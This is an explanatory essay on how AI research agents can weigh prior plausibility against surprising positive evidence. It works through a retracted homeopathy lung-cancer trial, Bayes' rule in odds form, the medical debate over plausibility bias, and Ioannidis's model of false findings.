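# How much weight AI research agents should give prior plausibility against new positive evidence

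## What is being weighed when a surprising positive result arrives?

An AI research agent is a system that searches for sources, reads them, analyses any available data, and reports a conclusion, mostly without a person checking each step. Sooner or later, the agent finds a positive result for a claim that nearly everything else it has learned counts against. How much that result should change its answer is an old problem in statistics and medicine, which supply most of the tools for thinking about it.

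Suppose a user asks an agent whether homeopathy helps people with lung cancer. Homeopaths make their remedies by repeatedly diluting and shaking a substance, often until probably none of it remains, and no known mechanism would let such a preparation slow a cancer. The agent finds a randomised trial. *Homeopathic Treatment as an Add-On Therapy May Improve Quality of Life* (Frass, Lechleitner and colleagues, 2020) reports on 150 patients with stage IV lung cancer, all of whom could also have conventional treatment. Of these, 51 were randomly assigned to homeopathic remedies and 47 to a placebo. The other 52 received neither, and the researchers recorded only how long they lived. Median survival was 435 days with homeopathy, 257 with placebo and 228 in the third group. The p-value for homeopathy against placebo was 0.010.

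An Austrian research-integrity agency asked the journal to retract the paper in 2022. Retraction Watch's *Homeopathy for cancer paper extensively corrected after watchdog agency requested retraction* (2024) reports that the agency found, among other things, that the team changed the study plan substantially during the trial and excluded many patients afterwards. The agency called both "suggestive of data manipulation". The journal retracted the paper on November 24, 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *COPE’s involvement leads to retraction of paper on homeopathy for lung cancer* (2025). In a draft of the notice, *The Oncologist* (2025) gave narrower reasons: the paper left out changes in dosing and potency, and the authors had not disclosed that the first author's clinic was marketing and prescribing the same products during the trial. Frass (2025) disputed the second point, replying that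 homeopathic doctors worldwide use the same unpatentable medicines.

A reader in late 2020 knew none of this, and an agent that reads only the abstract still won't. Deciding what to believe is harder before anyone has found a fault, so we consider the result as it looked in late 2020.

### What a p-value measures

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so at the outset the groups should differ only by luck. But luck can still put the hardier patients in one group. To allow for that, statisticians suppose that the treatment does nothing (the "null hypothesis") and calculate how often a trial would then show a difference at least as large as the one observed. That frequency is the p-value. If it is 0.010, a useless treatment would produce such a difference in about one trial in a hundred. By convention, researchers call a result positive, or "statistically significant",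 when p is 0.05 or less, so 5% of trials of useless treatments would produce positive results.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes much more than that the treatment is useless. It also assumes, for instance, that the team followed its protocol and did not choose its analysis because it gave a pleasing result. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if all of these assumptions held, but it doesn't show which one failed. The Austrian agency's complaints were about these other assumptions.

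People often read p = 0.010 as a 1% chance that the claim is false. On the blog Science-Based Medicine, the physician Kimball Atwood quotes the methodologist Steven Goodman as saying that the great majority of doctors, shown a surprising result with p = 0.05, will say there is at least a 95% chance that the treatment has an effect. But a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the treatment has no effect, so it cannot also be the probability that the treatment has no effect.

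When a condition is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test is wrong about few healthy people. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, considers a test for mild cognitive impairment that correctly clears 95% of healthy people and detects 80% of those affected. About 1% of the population has the condition. If 10,000 people are screened, the test detects 80 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 14% chance of having the condition.

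In a trial, the counterpart to the 80% is *power*, the probability that the trial comes out positive if the treatment works. Power grows with the number of patients and the size of the effect, and researchers planning a trial commonly aim for 80% power.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Power and the false-positive rate together show how much a positive result is worth. If the treatment works, the trial has an 80% chance of coming out positive; if it doesn't, 5%. The result is 16 times more probable in the first case than in the second, and this number is the *likelihood ratio*. The *prior probability*, or prior, is how probable the claim was before the new result, and the *posterior probability* is how probable it is afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

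posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A 10% chance is one chance for and nine against, or 1:9. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two. Here is the same positive trial, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, applied to four different priors:

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
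|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1:1 | 16:1 | about 94% |
| 10% | 1:9 | 16:9 | 64% |
| 1% | 1:99 | 16:99 | about 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1:9,999 | 16:9,999 | 0.16% |

The evidence is the same in every row, but it nearly settles the matter in the first and leaves the claim almost as implausible as before in the last. If a million claims each have a prior of 1 in 10,000, about 100 of them are true. Of those, 80 test positive, but so do nearly 50,000 of the false claims. Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) likewise argue in *Divine intervention?* that a significant result is less convincing for prayer or homeopathy than for a new anti-inflammatory drug that resembles drugs already known to work.

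Still, the result in the last row made the claim 16 times more probable. An agent that answers "there is no evidence" is therefore mistaken, even if it is right that the remedy almost certainly does not work.

The figure of 16 applies when a reader knows only that p fell below 0.05. Knowing the exact p-value gives a better estimate, which is often lower. Colquhoun simulated 100,000 trials of a real effect and 100,000 of no effect. The p-value fell between 0.045 and 0.05 in 1,424 of the first set and 511 of the second, a ratio of just under 3. The ratio is higher for smaller p-values. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) puts it at almost 100 for p = 0.001 in a well-powered experiment. The homeopathy trial's p-value of 0.010 lies between these, so 16 is probably a reasonable approximation if the trial had decent power and nothing else was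 wrong with it.

Those assumptions may well not hold. At 20% power, the ratio for a result below 0.05 drops from 16 to 4, and a claim with a 10% prior rises to only 31% instead of 64%. Bias also lowers the ratio because it makes false claims come out positive more often than they would by chance, as Ioannidis (2005) argued in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*.

### Where the prior comes from, and why it should not be zero

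Thompson and Radell (2021), in *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, name two sources for judging a treatment before the trial: earlier data on it or similar treatments, and theory, meaning whether its supposed mechanism fits accepted knowledge. "Plausibility" usually refers to the second. Atwood's longer list includes funding sources and the investigators' histories. These mostly affect how easily this particular result could have occurred if the claim were false, so they belong in the likelihood ratio. An agent that lowers the prior because of a conflict of interest and then discounts the trial for the same conflict counts it twice.

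Nobody can measure the prior for homeopathy precisely, yet the table shows that the conclusion depends heavily on it. If two readers agree on every detail of the trial but one starts at 1% and the other at 1 in 10,000, their final probabilities differ almost ninetyfold. This is a large part of why doctors still disagree about whether positive trials of implausible therapies should count as evidence at all.

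Some claims seem so implausible that a reader may give them a prior probability of zero without estimating it. In 2000, Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, split them at random into two groups, and had someone pray for one group (*Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, 2001). Mortality did not differ significantly, but the prayed-for patients had had shorter fevers (p = 0.04) and hospital stays (p = 0.01), years before the prayer. The article appeared in the *British Medical Journal*'s Christmas edition and, as *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee’s position* explains, was a joke with a serious point. Present events do not change past ones, so the prayer cannot have shortened the fevers.

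Even here a prior of exactly zero is a mistake, because no amount of evidence can raise it. For example, a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, chooses one, and throws three heads in a row. Someone who gives each coin an equal chance starts at odds of 1:2 on the double-headed coin. Three heads are eight times more probable with that coin than with a fair one, so the odds become 8:2, or 80%. Someone else is certain that the stranger chose a fair coin, so they start at zero, and multiplying by eight still gives zero. They would remain at zero even after a hundred heads in a row, when the first person would be almost certain that the coin was double-headed.

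The statistician Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of pure logic. Every other claim gets a probability in between, because otherwise no evidence could correct an error. Sceptical writers on medicine do not always follow the rule. Colquhoun, for example, supposes that every significant result in a series of homeopathy trials would be false, since the pills are the same as the placebo. That works as an illustration, but an agent that believed it would have a prior of 0 and could never learn otherwise. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is nearly as dismissive in practice, but evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would still bring the claim to about even odds.

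### What an agent already knows and what it finds

An AI system usually gets its prior and its evidence in different ways. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a now common design in which the agent repeatedly searches the web and fetches pages until it has a pool of evidence, then uses it to write a structured report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit among the providers of such tools. Other agents receive a dataset and write code to analyse it. These documents, data and tool results are *supplied evidence*.

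The language model that runs the agent also brings *trained-in knowledge*, which it learned from text before the task began. Researchers usually call this parametric knowledge, because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, and they call supplied knowledge contextual. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that trained-in knowledge can be incomplete or out of date, which is a main reason for giving models documents, but that models often ignore documents that contradict it. In the terms of *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the homeopathy trial creates a "context-memory" conflict. If the agent then finds the retraction notice as well, it has an "inter-context" conflict between two of its sources.

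The distinction between prior and new evidence only loosely matches the distinction between what a model learned in training and what it is given to read. An agent can look up earlier trials and basic chemistry and build a better prior from supplied documents than from memory. The model may also have seen this trial in training. Its estimate of the claim's probability would then already reflect the result, and updating on the paper would count the result twice.

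*Identity or Evidence?* (2026) points out that a recognisable gene, drug or study in a question may let an agent answer from prior knowledge when the task was meant to test its reasoning from the evidence. Homeopathy is easily recognised, so an agent could correctly reply that it doesn't work without giving the trial any weight, and the answer alone would not reveal this.

### Two ways to be wrong

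An agent can raise its belief further than the evidence warrants, which is *credulity*. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) observed language models accepting trial reports at face value even when the supposed treatment was a poison. An agent can also keep a low prior when the evidence should have raised it, which is *overconfident dismissal*. Zhang and Li (2026) describe something similar in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, where agents kept their original answer after the researchers had reversed the data.

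A small update can also produce far too high an estimate if the prior was too high. Thompson and Radell had 600 people read a short news story about a weight-loss therapy. One version described a fictitious "psychic reinforcement therapy" that worked by telepathy. Readers who learned of a single positive study gave it, on average, a 63% chance of having worked, against 69% for ordinary cognitive behavioural therapy. Readers told only that the study was still running gave the psychic therapy 48%. Going from 48% to 63% implies a likelihood ratio of less than 2, which is a modest update. That ratio is rough because the averages come from separate groups, but the error seems to be mostly in the initial 48%. Experience with statistics made no detectable difference.

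Which error matters more depends on what someone will do with the answer. Colquhoun considers a p-value near 0.05 worth another look, and says one's attitude should depend on weighing the loss from missing a real effect against the loss from announcing a false one. Suppose the posterior is 14%. For a laboratory choosing which of fifty easy-to-test leads to follow up, those odds may be excellent, and dismissing a real effect is the worse mistake. For a patient thinking of giving up chemotherapy for the same remedy, trusting a false effect is worse. The probability is 14% in both cases, and an agent that quietly lowers it to protect the patient gives the laboratory a wrong number.

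## Should a positive trial of an implausible therapy change anyone's mind?

By Bayes' rule, a positive trial should raise the probability that an implausible therapy works, though often not by enough to make it likely. Doctors have argued over this for decades, mostly about homeopathy and mostly without numbers. Calculating the probabilities shows that each side makes at least one false claim.

### Trials above mechanism

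In evidence-based medicine, which the physician David Sackett and others promoted from the 1990s, doctors are supposed to base treatment on the best research available, which for most treatments means randomised trials. Its founders mainly wanted to stop doctors from accepting a treatment just because the laboratory science looked right. Sackett's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranked reasoning from basic science at level 5, the lowest level of evidence. In a 2003 debate Edzard Ernst, Britain's first professor of complementary medicine, said that prior plausibility had become "less and less important", because the aim was to find out whether treatments work and trials were the main way to do so.

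Atwood, who quotes that remark on Science-Based Medicine, thinks the founders were right about new drugs but never imagined that anyone would run trials of remedies that contradict chemistry. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews evidence from trials, looked at homeopathy for dementia and concluded that, without evidence, it was not possible to comment. Atwood would have written that the probability of a specific effect is, "for all practical purposes, zero". Atwood's wording is better. Without trials, a reader who began at 1 in 10,000 has no reason to move from that prior, but "not possible to comment" suggests that the remedy is as likely to work as not.

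The surgeon David Gorski, in a 2012 post on Science-Based Medicine, also argues that some trials of a useless remedy come out positive through luck or poor design, and that journals are more likely to publish those. A reviewer who ranks trials above everything else will keep finding such remedies "promising", as Cochrane did with a homeopathic flu treatment.

Doctors can judge a treatment's plausibility without knowing how it works. The neurologist Steven Novella, also writing on Science-Based Medicine, sorts treatments into three grades. The first have a known mechanism that should produce the effect. For the second, there is no reason either to expect an effect or to rule one out. The third, which include homeopathy, could work only if well-tested laws of physics and chemistry were wrong. Novella says that if good trials had shown antibiotics curing stomach ulcers before anyone knew of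 the bacterium responsible, doctors should have used them and looked for the reason later. He would require far more evidence only when a treatment contradicts basic science.

The statistician Steve Simon objected that thoughtful practitioners of evidence-based medicine already consider mechanisms. Sackett did write in 1996 that the evidence doctors need sometimes comes from the basic sciences. Atwood replied that Sackett meant this for questions on which there are no trials. That reading leaves open what a doctor should do when a trial conflicts with a law of chemistry.

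### The homeopathic physicians' case

Homeopathic physicians answer that the sceptics are the biased ones. *Homeopathy in upper respiratory tract infections?* (Rutten, Lewith and colleagues, 2010) calls this "plausibility bias" and argues that "the same level of supporting clinical trial evidence" should suffice for every scientific development. Quackometer's *Dr Peter Fisher and "Plausibility Bias"* (2011), a hostile blog post, quotes that demand and a warning from Martin Chaplin, who studies the supposed memory of water, that people who ask for less proof of ideas they already hold "may be easily misled". Peter Fisher, a co-author of the 2010 paper and clinical director of the Royal London Hospital for Integrated Medicine, argued that homeopathy and antibiotics have about equal trial evidence for coughs and colds, yet doctors prescribe only the antibiotics.

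Rutten, Mathie, Fisher and colleagues are homeopathic physicians and researchers who say they accept the scientific outlook. In *Plausibility and evidence* (2013), they trace the dispute over homeopathy to what each side believed before looking at the trials. Reviewers of those trials have reached conclusions ranging from "comparable to conventional medicine" to no effect beyond placebo, so the same trials evidently allow different readings. They also argue that calling homeopathy impossible is itself unscientific, because a scientific statement has to be precise and testable.

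Some defenders of homeopathy borrow an analogy from the philosopher Susan Haack. A crossword answer has to fit both its clue and the answers that cross it, which may themselves be wrong. Here the clue is the evidence on whether homeopathy works, and the crossing answers are beliefs about how it could. These defenders think sceptics let those beliefs keep them from considering the evidence.

They also give three reasons for their own, higher prior. Small doses of some poisons stimulate an organism that larger doses harm (hormesis). Laboratory studies report effects from extreme dilutions. And when doctors added homeopathy to conventional treatment, many patients who had not been getting better improved, an experience that they say "gradually updated our belief".

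The crossword analogy supports Gorski's argument at least as well. He points out that the crossing entries here are long-settled answers from physics, chemistry and biology. Hormesis requires a small dose of the substance, which many homeopathic remedies don't contain. The physicians themselves report that no positive laboratory result was stable enough for every team to reproduce. The patients' recoveries are even weaker evidence, because people tend to try something new when they feel worst, and many of them would have improved anyway. If just as many would have recovered after taking a useless remedy, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such recoveries shouldn't change the odds that the remedy works.

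### One bar or one prior

"The same level of evidence" can mean the same trial result or the same final confidence. A doctor who wants to be 95% sure that a treatment works needs a likelihood ratio of 19 if the prior is 50%, about 1,900 if it is 1%, and about 190,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. The homeopathic physicians would instead accept the same trial result for every treatment. Doctors would then call two treatments proven after positive trials with a ratio of 16, even if one rose from 50% to 94% and the other from 1% to only 14%.

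The two policies agree only if every treatment has the same prior. Quackometer argues that evidence-based medicine implicitly assumes this, and that the assumption usually causes few problems because most treatments that reach patients in trials have a reasonable chance of working. In the post's example, a five-year-old runs in from the garden, where a bush is shaking, and reports either a dog or a tiger. The shaking bush and the child's word may well convince a parent in southern England that there is a dog outside, but not a tiger.

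One can defend the uniform bar without using a prior. A regulator might adopt p < 0.05 as a procedure to stop officials from favouring treatments they happen to like. If the trials are sound, about 5% of the useless treatments tested will pass, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But the regulator still won't know what share of the approved treatments are useless, because that depends on how many useless ones were submitted, as Ioannidis's formula shows. Anyone who reads "passed" as "probably works" is therefore relying on an unstated prior.

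Fisher's comparison with antibiotics has some force. Novella, in Science-Based Medicine's *Homeopathy and plausibility*, agrees that reviews fail to show a benefit from routine antibiotics for these infections, and he is consistent in concluding that doctors should stop prescribing them routinely. Doctors also seem to have given a respectable treatment more credit than its trials justified, which is the mistake Chaplin warned about.

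### Whose prior, and when they set it

Rutten (2008), in *How can we change beliefs?*, accepts Bayes' rule but doubts that it can settle the dispute between homeopaths and sceptics. The two sides have different priors, and Rutten argues that starting from a paradigm, as each side does, "prevents common updating".

Different priors alone would not prevent agreement. A reader who gives the therapy a 1% chance of working and one who gives it 1 in 10,000 both multiply their odds by 16 after the same trial. After four such trials, if independent and free of bias, the first reader is above 99% and the second is at 87%. Atwood also argues in an earlier post on Science-Based Medicine that a run of good results should bring sceptics and enthusiasts into agreement, provided that both find the data credible.

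The two sides disagree mainly about that proviso. An editorial published with Rutten's paper, *Bayes, bias and plausibility* (2008), cites an example about the murder trial of O. J. Simpson, in which jurors' attitudes to the police were decisive. A juror who suspects the police of planting evidence may have an ordinary prior about guilt but give that evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1. Sceptics who distrust homeopathy trials are in the same position, and better trials might persuade them where arguing about paradigms won't help much.

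A subjective prior isn't necessarily arbitrary, either. No observation rules out Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with memories and old books. In *Evidence and simplicity*, Sehon and Stanley argue that a preference for simpler theories keeps people from believing such hypotheses, and they reject homeopathy on the same ground. Simplicity is a reason for a low prior that doesn't depend on anyone's taste, though it doesn't determine how low the prior should be.

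Without an agreed prior, readers can change theirs after seeing a result to protect the conclusion they started with. If a sceptic starts at 1% and a positive trial multiplies the odds by 16, the posterior should be 14%. But if the sceptic then decides that the prior was really about 1 in 1,600, the posterior is 1%, which is where the sceptic started. An enthusiast can do the reverse after a negative trial. Atwood admits that opinion already enters medical judgments "largely post hoc", and wants researchers to state and justify their priors openly. That prevents the problem only if they do so before they see the result. Later revisions can be honest, since a reader may learn only afterwards how dilute the remedy was. One test is whether the reader would have made the same revision if the trial had been negative.

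### Whether such a trial can ever be significant

Pandolfi and Carreras (2018) go further than the bloggers. In *Why Current Statistics of Complementary Alternative Medicine Clinical Trials is Invalid*, they argue that trials of alternative medicine can achieve "no real statistical significance" once the analysis includes the prior.

Their calculation starts from the odds that the treatment does nothing. They multiply these by the *minimum Bayes factor*, e^(−z²/2), where z is how many standard errors the result is from zero. This form of Bayes factor is the inverse of a likelihood ratio, and the minimum is the value most favourable to the treatment. For p = 0.05, z is 1.96 and the factor is about 0.15. If the prior odds are 9:1 against the treatment, the probability that it does nothing is still 57%.

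One of Pandolfi and Carreras's examples is a trial of moxibustion, in which practitioners apply hot mugwort to a point on the foot to turn a baby lying bottom-first in the womb. The p-value was 0.01. Starting again from 9:1 odds against the treatment, they find a 26% probability that it does nothing, and because this is well above 5% they count the trial as a failure. But that leaves up to a 74% chance that moxibustion turns babies, which is a remarkable amount for a sceptic to concede after one trial. The problem is the prior, which gives moxibustion a 10% chance of working before anyone has tested it. That is hard to reconcile with their description of such treatments as close to impossible.

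Their own figures also refute the general claim. With the same 9:1 odds and p = 0.001, the probability of no effect falls to 4.3%, which they call "just significant". A much lower prior just requires stronger evidence. By their formula, a remedy with a 1 in 10,000 prior probability of working could reach 95% with a p-value a little under one in a million, which a large enough trial of a real effect could produce. They also make an error about acupuncture for headache, giving it even odds because needles might release the body's own opioids, but then reporting 4.3% again when the formula gives about 0.4%.

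Their discussion of Daryl Bem's experiments on precognition has a different problem. Eight of Bem's nine experiments had statistically significant results. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for all nine and found substantial evidence for precognition in one (about 6 to 1) and substantial evidence against it in three. Pandolfi and Carreras present this as the effect of taking a low prior into account. But a Bayes factor leaves out the prior probability that precognition exists, so the evidence was weak even before anyone considered plausibility.

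They argue more convincingly that a trial showing acupuncture relieves headaches would not support the theory that needles rebalance vital fluids. Rutten agrees that a trial can count against the placebo explanation but cannot identify a mechanism. So "acupuncture relieves headaches" and "acupuncture restores the balance of yin and yang" need separate priors. Calling a treatment "alternative" doesn't establish its prior either. Kremling and Schildmann (2025), in *Defining complementary and alternative medicine*, give the example of vitamin C, which some patients take for cancer and which is the best treatment for scurvy.

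A claim with a low prior can still be tested, unless that prior is zero. The science-based medicine writers are not quite consistent on this. Novella says that enough clinical evidence could prove even the most implausible claim. Gorski would start to reconsider homeopathy if it reproducibly cured an incurable disease such as metastatic pancreatic cancer. But Atwood praises the clear thinking of an editorial in which Ernst and a co-author announced that "our minds have closed down on homeopathy", which amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

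Even when luck is an unlikely explanation, the chance of error or fraud limits how much a single trial can show. Suppose that one in a hundred trials of useless remedies gives a spectacular result because of undetected error or fraud. Then no spectacular trial can have a likelihood ratio above 100, even with a p-value of one in a billion, and a remedy that began at 1 in 10,000 gets only to about 1%. A commenter on the Quackometer post quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes making a similar point, that astonishing data tend to revive rival explanations that started out less improbable. Researchers have to make those explanations improbable too if they want to get past the limit, for instance by having sceptics run the next trial.

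### Counting implausibility twice

An implausible remedy should have a low prior, and a badly run trial should have a low likelihood ratio. A reader who also lowers the likelihood ratio because the remedy is implausible counts the implausibility twice. If a trial's likelihood ratio should be 16 and the reader lowers it to 4 for that reason, a 1% prior rises to 4% instead of 14%.

Some faults count against a trial however plausible the treatment is. *Another flawed trial of homeopathy reports positive findings* (Ernst, 2016) describes a trial in which children with colds and similar infections received either standard treatment alone or standard treatment plus homeopathic tablets. The group on standard treatment alone got no dummy tablets, so families could tell who was getting something extra, and that alone might produce a difference. The same objection would apply if the tablets had contained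 an antibiotic.

Some doctors give cancer patients mistletoe extracts, and *Statement to an Insufficient Systematic Review on Viscum album L. Therapy* accuses a team that reviewed the trials of rating them as more prone to bias when the results favoured mistletoe. Two trial reports gave no details of how staff kept the randomisation list confidential, yet the reviewers rated the resulting risk of bias as low in the trial that found no benefit and unclear in the one that found some. They also gave a low-risk rating to an unfavourable trial with 22.2% of its data missing and a high-risk rating to a favourable one with a 14.7% drop-out rate, although that trial included a check on whether the drop-outs affected its result. If the complaint is accurate, the ratings already penalise favourable results, so anyone who combines them with a low prior discounts those results twice.

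Homeopaths face the same accusation. In *Homeopathy proof of concept or proof of misconduct*, Ernst (2014) says that a review co-written by Mathie, who also co-wrote both papers on plausibility bias, wrongly marked down Ernst's own trial for selective reporting. Without that mark, Ernst says, his trial would have been the only one in the review with an "A" rating, and its main result would probably have turned the review's overall finding against homeopathy.

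Some experimental evidence supports the homeopaths' suspicion. Thompson and Radell cite a study by Resch, Ernst and Garrow in which experts thought less of a finding, and were less willing to see it published, when it was implausible. A low prior might justify part of that reaction, but it could not justify giving a trial a lower mark for randomisation or blinding.

Sceptics have a good reason to search a surprising trial for faults, because if the remedy doesn't work, something else produced the result. But someone who looks harder will find more faults in almost any trial. Reviewers could avoid this problem by rating the methods with the treatment's name and the result hidden.

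Double counting can also favor a remedy. Ernst (2026), in *Yes plausibility matters but biological plausibility is not everything*, distinguishes biological plausibility, which requires a credible pathway from treatment to effect, from clinical plausibility, which depends on whether the effect fits what doctors see in patients. Ernst includes clinical trials among the grounds for clinical plausibility. A reader who raises a remedy's clinical plausibility because of a positive trial, and then updates that higher prior on the same trial, counts the trial twice.

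### Testing, believing and treating

In a companion post, Ernst suggests using plausibility to decide which treatments to test, to interpret results (including whether an association is causal), and to write treatment guidelines. People on both sides often argue about these three uses as if they were one decision.

Whether to run a trial depends on cost and ethics as well as the prior. Atwood describes an uncontrolled study in which homeopaths treated 24 children with acute ear infections. Sixteen had persistent or recurrent symptoms, and the investigators prescribed no painkillers to any of them. Atwood expected a colleague, the chief of paediatrics at a Boston-area hospital, to agree that this was unethical. The colleague instead asked whether the treatment's being unproven was exactly why the study should be allowed. In another post, Ernst proposed that highly implausible treatments should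 show a reproducible effect in the laboratory before anyone tries them on patients. But Simon sees some value in testing therapies that many people already use, even without a scientific reason to think they work.

Ernst's policy seems sensible for most cases, but reviewers who follow it could easily overlook that if nobody tests a remedy because it is implausible, the lack of trials is not further evidence against it.

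Once somebody has run a trial, its cost and ethics should not affect what a reader concludes from it, even if nobody should have run it. An agent with good reasons to advise against funding more homeopathy research still has to weigh the existing trials by their likelihood ratios.

Deciding whether to recommend a treatment means weighing its chance of benefit against side effects, price and the alternatives a patient would give up. Ernst proposes that guideline panels rate plausibility in a separate step, which could strengthen or weaken their recommendation. This would let doctors see how the panel had reasoned. But if the panel has already used a low prior to estimate the chance of benefit, weakening the recommendation for implausibility would count the same doubt twice.

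### Explaining implausibility to readers

The experiment with the telepathic weight-loss therapy also tested whether an explanation would make readers more sceptical. Thompson and Radell recruited 600 readers, most of them online, and randomly assigned 100 to each of six news stories. Three stories were about the psychic therapy and three were about cognitive behavioural therapy. One story about each therapy followed the positive result with a comment from the study's researchers. In the psychic version, the researchers said that the therapy had no sound scientific basis, that significant differences can occur by chance, and that theirs was probably a fluke.

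Average belief in the psychic therapy was 63.1% without the comment and 48.5% with it. The share of sceptics, meaning readers who put the chance at 30% or less, rose from 16% to 37%. About two-thirds of those who read the comment still put the chance at 40% or more. A matching comment in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy made little difference to average belief, which was 69.2% without it and 66.6% with it.

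Readers who had heard no result also put the chance at about 48%, so the explanation roughly cancelled the effect of the positive study. Readers still thought a diet by telepathy had about an even chance of working. If they had taken the explanation as a reason for a low prior, their estimate should have been far lower.

Reasoning about plausibility may not explain all of the drop. The comment combined a reason for doubt with a verdict, and some readers may have deferred to researchers who called their own finding a fluke. The question also asked for a judgment "based on the information in the article", which some may have taken as an instruction to ignore everything else they knew. Readers' willingness to try the therapy or recommend it averaged 6.4 out of 8 without the comment and 5.7 with it. The analysis did not support an effect of how the story presented the results.

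An agent that reports "one positive trial, but the mechanism is implausible" may therefore leave its reader's estimate near 50%. The agent could state its own estimate, such as 1 in 600, but nobody has shown that this would work better, since none of the six stories included such a number.

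## How often are positive findings false when most tested claims are wrong?

An agent needs a prior before it can report a probability such as "about 1 in 600". One source is the base rate, the share of true claims among all the claims of that kind that researchers test. Ioannidis used base rates to argue that most published findings are false, and an agent can use the same arithmetic to get a starting estimate for a claim it knows little else about.

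### Counting true and false positives

Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. With 80% power, 80 of the true claims come out positive. With a 5% false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 false claims also come out positive. So 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true. This share is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). Bayes' rule also gives 64% for a 10% prior, because it is the same calculation done with odds instead of counts.

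Ioannidis writes R for the ratio of true to false claims (here 100 to 900, or 1/9), α for the false-positive rate and 1 − β for power:

PPV = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out that the odds that a positive finding is true equal the prior odds, R, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, (1 − β)/α.

A field can test mostly wrong claims and still publish mostly true findings. Most positive findings are true as long as (1 − β)R is larger than α, where 1 − β is power and R is the ratio of true to false claims among those tested. With α at 0.05, the base rate of true claims has to be above 5.9% at 80% power and above 20% at 20% power.

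Some research falls far below these limits. Ioannidis imagines a scan of 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, in which perhaps ten links are real. At 60% power, the scan finds six of them along with about 5,000 false ones, so each positive result has about a 0.12% chance of being true. Geneticists now use a much stricter threshold, p < 0.00000005. In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) calculates that with this threshold and 80% power, 95% of findings would be true even if only one in 840,000 tested variants had a real link.

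Larger studies alone would not achieve this. Even if studies detected every real effect, 5% of the false claims would still test positive at a threshold of 0.05. In the field with 1,000 claims, that means 100 true positives and 45 false ones, so the PPV cannot go above 69%.

A field's base rate can hide large differences within it. Pollanen describes a field where half the claims have a 2% prior and half have 18%. The average prior is 10%, but the PPV is 25% in the first half and 78% in the second. Across the whole field, 64% of positive findings are true, the same as if every claim had a 10% prior. Pollanen averages the two PPVs to 51% and concludes that mixing the two kinds of claim makes the field less reliable, but that average gives both halves equal weight when the second produces nearly three times as many positive findings. For a single finding, though, 64% is too high if the claim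 comes from the first half and too low if it comes from the second. An agent should therefore use the base rate of the narrowest class of claims for which it has decent data.

### The bias term

The calculation so far assumes that false claims come out positive only by chance. Ioannidis adds a term, u, for the share of analyses that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive for reasons other than chance, such as excluding certain patients afterwards or changing the outcome they were measuring. He assumes that u is the same for true and false claims.

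Take the same 1,000 claims and let u be 0.2. The tests missed 20 of the true claims, and bias turns 4 of those into positive findings. It does the same to 171 of the 855 false claims that had correctly come out negative. The field now has 84 true findings and 216 false ones, and its PPV has dropped from 64% to 28%. The likelihood ratio shows why:

likelihood ratio = (1 − β + uβ) / [α + u(1 − α)] = 0.84 / 0.24 = 3.5

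Without bias, the ratio was 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. Bias hardly changes the numerator but makes the denominator almost five times as large.

Ioannidis calculated the PPV, the share of positive findings that are true, for several kinds of research. For a good randomised trial with an even chance of success beforehand and a bias (u) of 0.1, it is 85%. For a small early-phase trial it is 23%, and for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, with one true claim for every ten false ones and a u of 0.3, it is 20%. Large trials are a minority of the literature, so he claimed that most findings are false. But he chose the values of u and the prior odds (R) by judgment, and the result depends heavily on both.

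### Objections to the proof

In *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that many medical findings are less certain than readers think, but deny that anyone has proved most of them false.

Goodman and Greenland first object that u treats very different practices as equally harmful. Suppose a heart drug has no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a clear effect on how well the heart pumps (p = 0.001). The researchers might emphasise the second result, leave out the first, or manipulate the data until the drug appears to save lives. Only manipulation creates false evidence, because the other two practices may mislead readers about deaths but don't weaken the evidence on pumping. They therefore think the model suits fraud and manipulation, which are probably rarer than selective reporting.

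A u of only 0.1, which Ioannidis assigns to trials with minimal bias, nearly triples the false-positive rate and reduces the likelihood ratio from 16 to 5.7. A u of 0.3 reduces the ratio to 2.6.

The model also treats all significant results alike. A p-value of exactly 0.001 has a likelihood ratio of almost 100, which should raise a claim's probability from 1% to 50%. Because the model uses only the fact that the p-value is below 0.05, it raises the probability to just 14%. They argue that once bias is added, no study could persuade anyone of a claim that started out unlikely. In Ioannidis's examples, only designs with a prior of at least 50% reach a PPV of 50%.

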